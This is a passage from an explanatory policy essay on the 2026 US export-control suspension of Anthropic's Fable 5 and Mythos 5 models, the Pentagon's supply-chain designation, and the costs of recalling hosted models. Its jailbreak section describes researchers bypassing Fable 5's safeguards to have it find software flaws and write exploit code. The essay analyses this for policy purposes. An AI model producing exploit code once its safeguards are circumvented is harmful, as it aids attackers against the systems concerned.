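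Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show which passport somebody holds. If an airline had built its assistant on Fable 5, Anthropic would also have had to work out the nationality of passengers it knew nothing about. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

Some customers got Mythos 5 back two weeks later. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after it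 disappeared, though customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

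*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. In his view, the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, so export controls were a reluctant last resort.

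Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. The company also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a finding like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

Anthropic then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. It reported on 30 June that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older Claude model. CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts had made the same argument.

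The public evidence about this demonstration favours Anthropic. Most of it came from Anthropic, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could have contradicted it, and the government never published its own evidence. The AI testing centre at the Commerce Department, the department that had sent the letter, also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

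The government may have been more worried about what would come next. A method that exposes minor flaws might expose serious ones after a week of refinement, and Anthropic itself thought that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. That risk is a good reason to be able to withdraw a model quickly, but a weaker reason to withdraw one over abilities that several competitors already offered.

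To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, and sends them to Opus 4.8. A developer who had chosen a fixed version of Fable 5 would still have noticed a change in July, because choosing a fixed version doesn't stop the filters around the model from changing. Programmers bore much of the burden of the settlement, which Bove (2026) called "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

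### Whether using a model remotely is an export

US export law covers technical information as well as goods. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a French colleague, the law treats this as an export to France, even if the blueprints never leave the room. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

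A model's weights fit these rules best because they are a technology that someone could carry abroad, but a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Rozenshtein points out that controlling only the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

To reach ordinary users, the government had to treat their use of the model as an export too. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

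The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers might count as exports. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone in Berlin, useful technical information would have gone abroad even though the weights had not, and export law's broad definition of technology might cover that information. However, this argument applies only to dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block them.

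Mayer Brown reports that the letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking ability gave some factual basis for that concern, but found no precedent for addressing it with a worldwide rule.

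Because the Commerce Department withdrew the controls before the courts had settled the legal questions, it could impose similar ones again. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He noted that the same office was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue.

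### What customers did

At least one customer asked a judge to overturn the order. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Most customers probably went back to the model they had used the week before, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many did this, how many moved to a competitor, or how much work they lost. The organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software had a harder time, because they lost the strongest tool available for the job. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access after its American partners had regained it.

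The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed a way to check the nationality of people using their AI. The analyst firm Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that businesses either use open models they can own or avoid the newest models.

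Using a model one generation behind the newest is easy and would have worked in June. But it wouldn't protect a company from outages, and the older model will be retired sooner. It is also useless to a security team that needs the strongest model because attackers may soon have something similar.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in another dispute with the government, about who decides what a hosted model may do. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, and Anthropic refused them in February.

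Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and that three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By April, MeriTalk reported, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other work.

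The Pentagon designated Anthropic twice, under different laws, and courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

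On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the other designation. The law in that case concerns the risk that someone will sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, which is unlike typical sabotage, but the majority concluded that the department could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. It pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the two sides had disagreed about Claude's use in a military operation that was under way.

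On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under that law stands.

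Any customer might share the Pentagon's worry, since a hospital or a bank also depends on a supplier that can decide what its model refuses to do. Moving the model onto the customer's own servers would only partly help, because training builds some of the refusals into the weights. But most customers deal with this by choosing another supplier, and the Pentagon could have done the same without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

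The majority's reasoning also makes a safeguard a reason for exclusion. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. An AI company that wants military customers now has some reason to build fewer restrictions into its models, or at least to argue about them less.

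### Banks that share a supplier

Financial regulators worry more about many customers failing together than about any one failing. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20 group of large economies, published a report on AI in October 2025. When announcing the report, the FSB (2025) said that the criticality, concentration and substitutability of AI suppliers can make institutions vulnerable.

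If ten banks use the same model, an outage is a nuisance when they use it to draft advertisements but critical when they use it to decide which payments look fraudulent. In the second case, all ten may have to choose at the same moment between stopping payments and letting them through unchecked. The severity depends on how quickly they can switch to a substitute, and if all ten turn to the same backup, they may overload it.

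A bank may not know how much it depends on one AI model. It might buy fraud detection, customer service and document software from three companies without realising that all three use Claude. The FSB report acknowledges that dependence on outside suppliers is particularly hard to monitor, because data are scarce and AI systems are opaque and change quickly. Regulators therefore have good reasons to worry about concentration, but they can't yet say how much of the financial system would stop working if one AI provider failed.

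So far they have mostly given guidance. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on draft practices for institutions to manage concentration risk and plan for the loss of an outside AI supplier, according to Linklaters. The drafts are not meant to set an international standard. On 31 August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the risks of frontier models, especially to cybersecurity. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he wanted authorities to support the safe release of these models, and institutions to ensure they and their critical suppliers could recover from disruption.

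Supervisors have stronger powers over some of the companies that host the models. In November 2025 EU authorities published their first list of technology suppliers that are critical to finance and subject to direct oversight. The 19 suppliers included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaving out the two developers made sense if banks reached the models mainly through those clouds, but it makes less sense for a failure like the one on 23 November, or for an order that affects one developer's models on every cloud.

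### Recall as a safeguard and a weakness

Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, Anthropic could withdraw it from all users within hours. That speed might have prevented a disaster if testers had found an easy way to make the model attack power grids. It also meant that users everywhere could lose access to a model because of one disputed letter on a Friday evening.

A recall does little good if attackers can use another model. Withdrawing Fable 5 over the flaws it could find gave defenders very little time, because Kimi K2.7 could find them too. Moonshot has also published the weights of many Kimi models, and no government can recall published weights.

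The disruption a recall causes depends on how much people rely on the model. The June recall was a fairly mild case, since Fable 5 was three days old and older Claude models were still available. If the order had come a year later, companies might have rebuilt their software around the model and forgotten how to do some of the work without it. A recall therefore becomes more disruptive as a model ages, while its benefit tends to shrink as competitors catch up. Governments should be most willing to recall a model just after its release, and they need better evidence the longer they wait.

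A recall can also be narrower than a full shutdown. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, users got the previous version back and could keep working. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until it fixed the problem, which would have left Fable 5 available for tax questions and translations. This wouldn't have been fully reliable, because a jailbreak that fools one classifier may fool a stricter one too. But it would have matched the danger much better than a rule about nationality, which Anthropic could obey only by switching everything off.

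### Comparing the remedies

No remedy deals with outages, changes and orders equally well, and one of them makes recall impossible.

| Remedy | Outage | Update or retirement | Government order | Can the provider still recall a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same provider | Helps if only one model fails | Helps, after testing | Helped in June, because the order named only two models | Yes |
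| A model from another provider | Helps, unless both depend on a supplier that has failed | Helps, after testing | Helps, unless the order covers both | Yes |
| A notice period | No help | Gives time to test | Helps only if the danger can wait | Yes, but later |
| The customer's own copy of an open-weight model | Helps, if the customer's servers are reliable | The model changes only when the customer changes it | An order could ban its use but not disable the copy | No |
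| A process set out in law | No help | No help, unless the law also covers retirements | Should prevent some mistaken orders | Yes |

For most deployers, a tested fallback from another provider is the best value. It protects against outages, the most common problem, and leaves the recall power intact. The fallback needs the same safety testing as the main model because providers differ greatly, as the election and jailbreak results described earlier show. Otherwise, a company's customer-service bot could become much easier to abuse whenever its usual provider is down.

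Notice periods work well for retirements, where running the old model for another two months does no serious harm. They are poorly suited to emergencies, because announcing a dangerous model's shutdown two weeks ahead gives anyone who wants to misuse it two weeks to do so.

Owning a copy of a model gives the most protection, and for a hospital outside the United States it may be the only defence against a US government order to cut off access. A modest open-weight model that can handle urgent tasks for a few days is enough for this purpose and adds little danger. Publishing the weights of the strongest models so that customers never lose them would be a much worse trade-off, because any attacker could keep them permanently too.

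Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Anthropic points out that governments have no shared standard for when to act, so agreement on how to rate jailbreaks would help.

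A statute alone wouldn't be enough. The supply-chain law that the Pentagon used already requires a written finding, notice to the company, a chance to reply and a conclusion that no milder measure is reasonably available. It lets the department delay the notice in urgent cases and gives the company a right to go to court. Anthropic still had to wait more than six months for a decision, on which the judges split two to one, and a model could be obsolete by then.

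A recall law would need to make it faster both to suspend a model and to restore it. One workable version would let the government suspend a model at once, but the suspension would expire after, say, seven days unless independent testers had seen the evidence and confirmed that the model added something dangerous to what was already available. Under that rule, Commerce could still have sent its letter on 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to show the testers that Fable 5 could do something dangerous that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.
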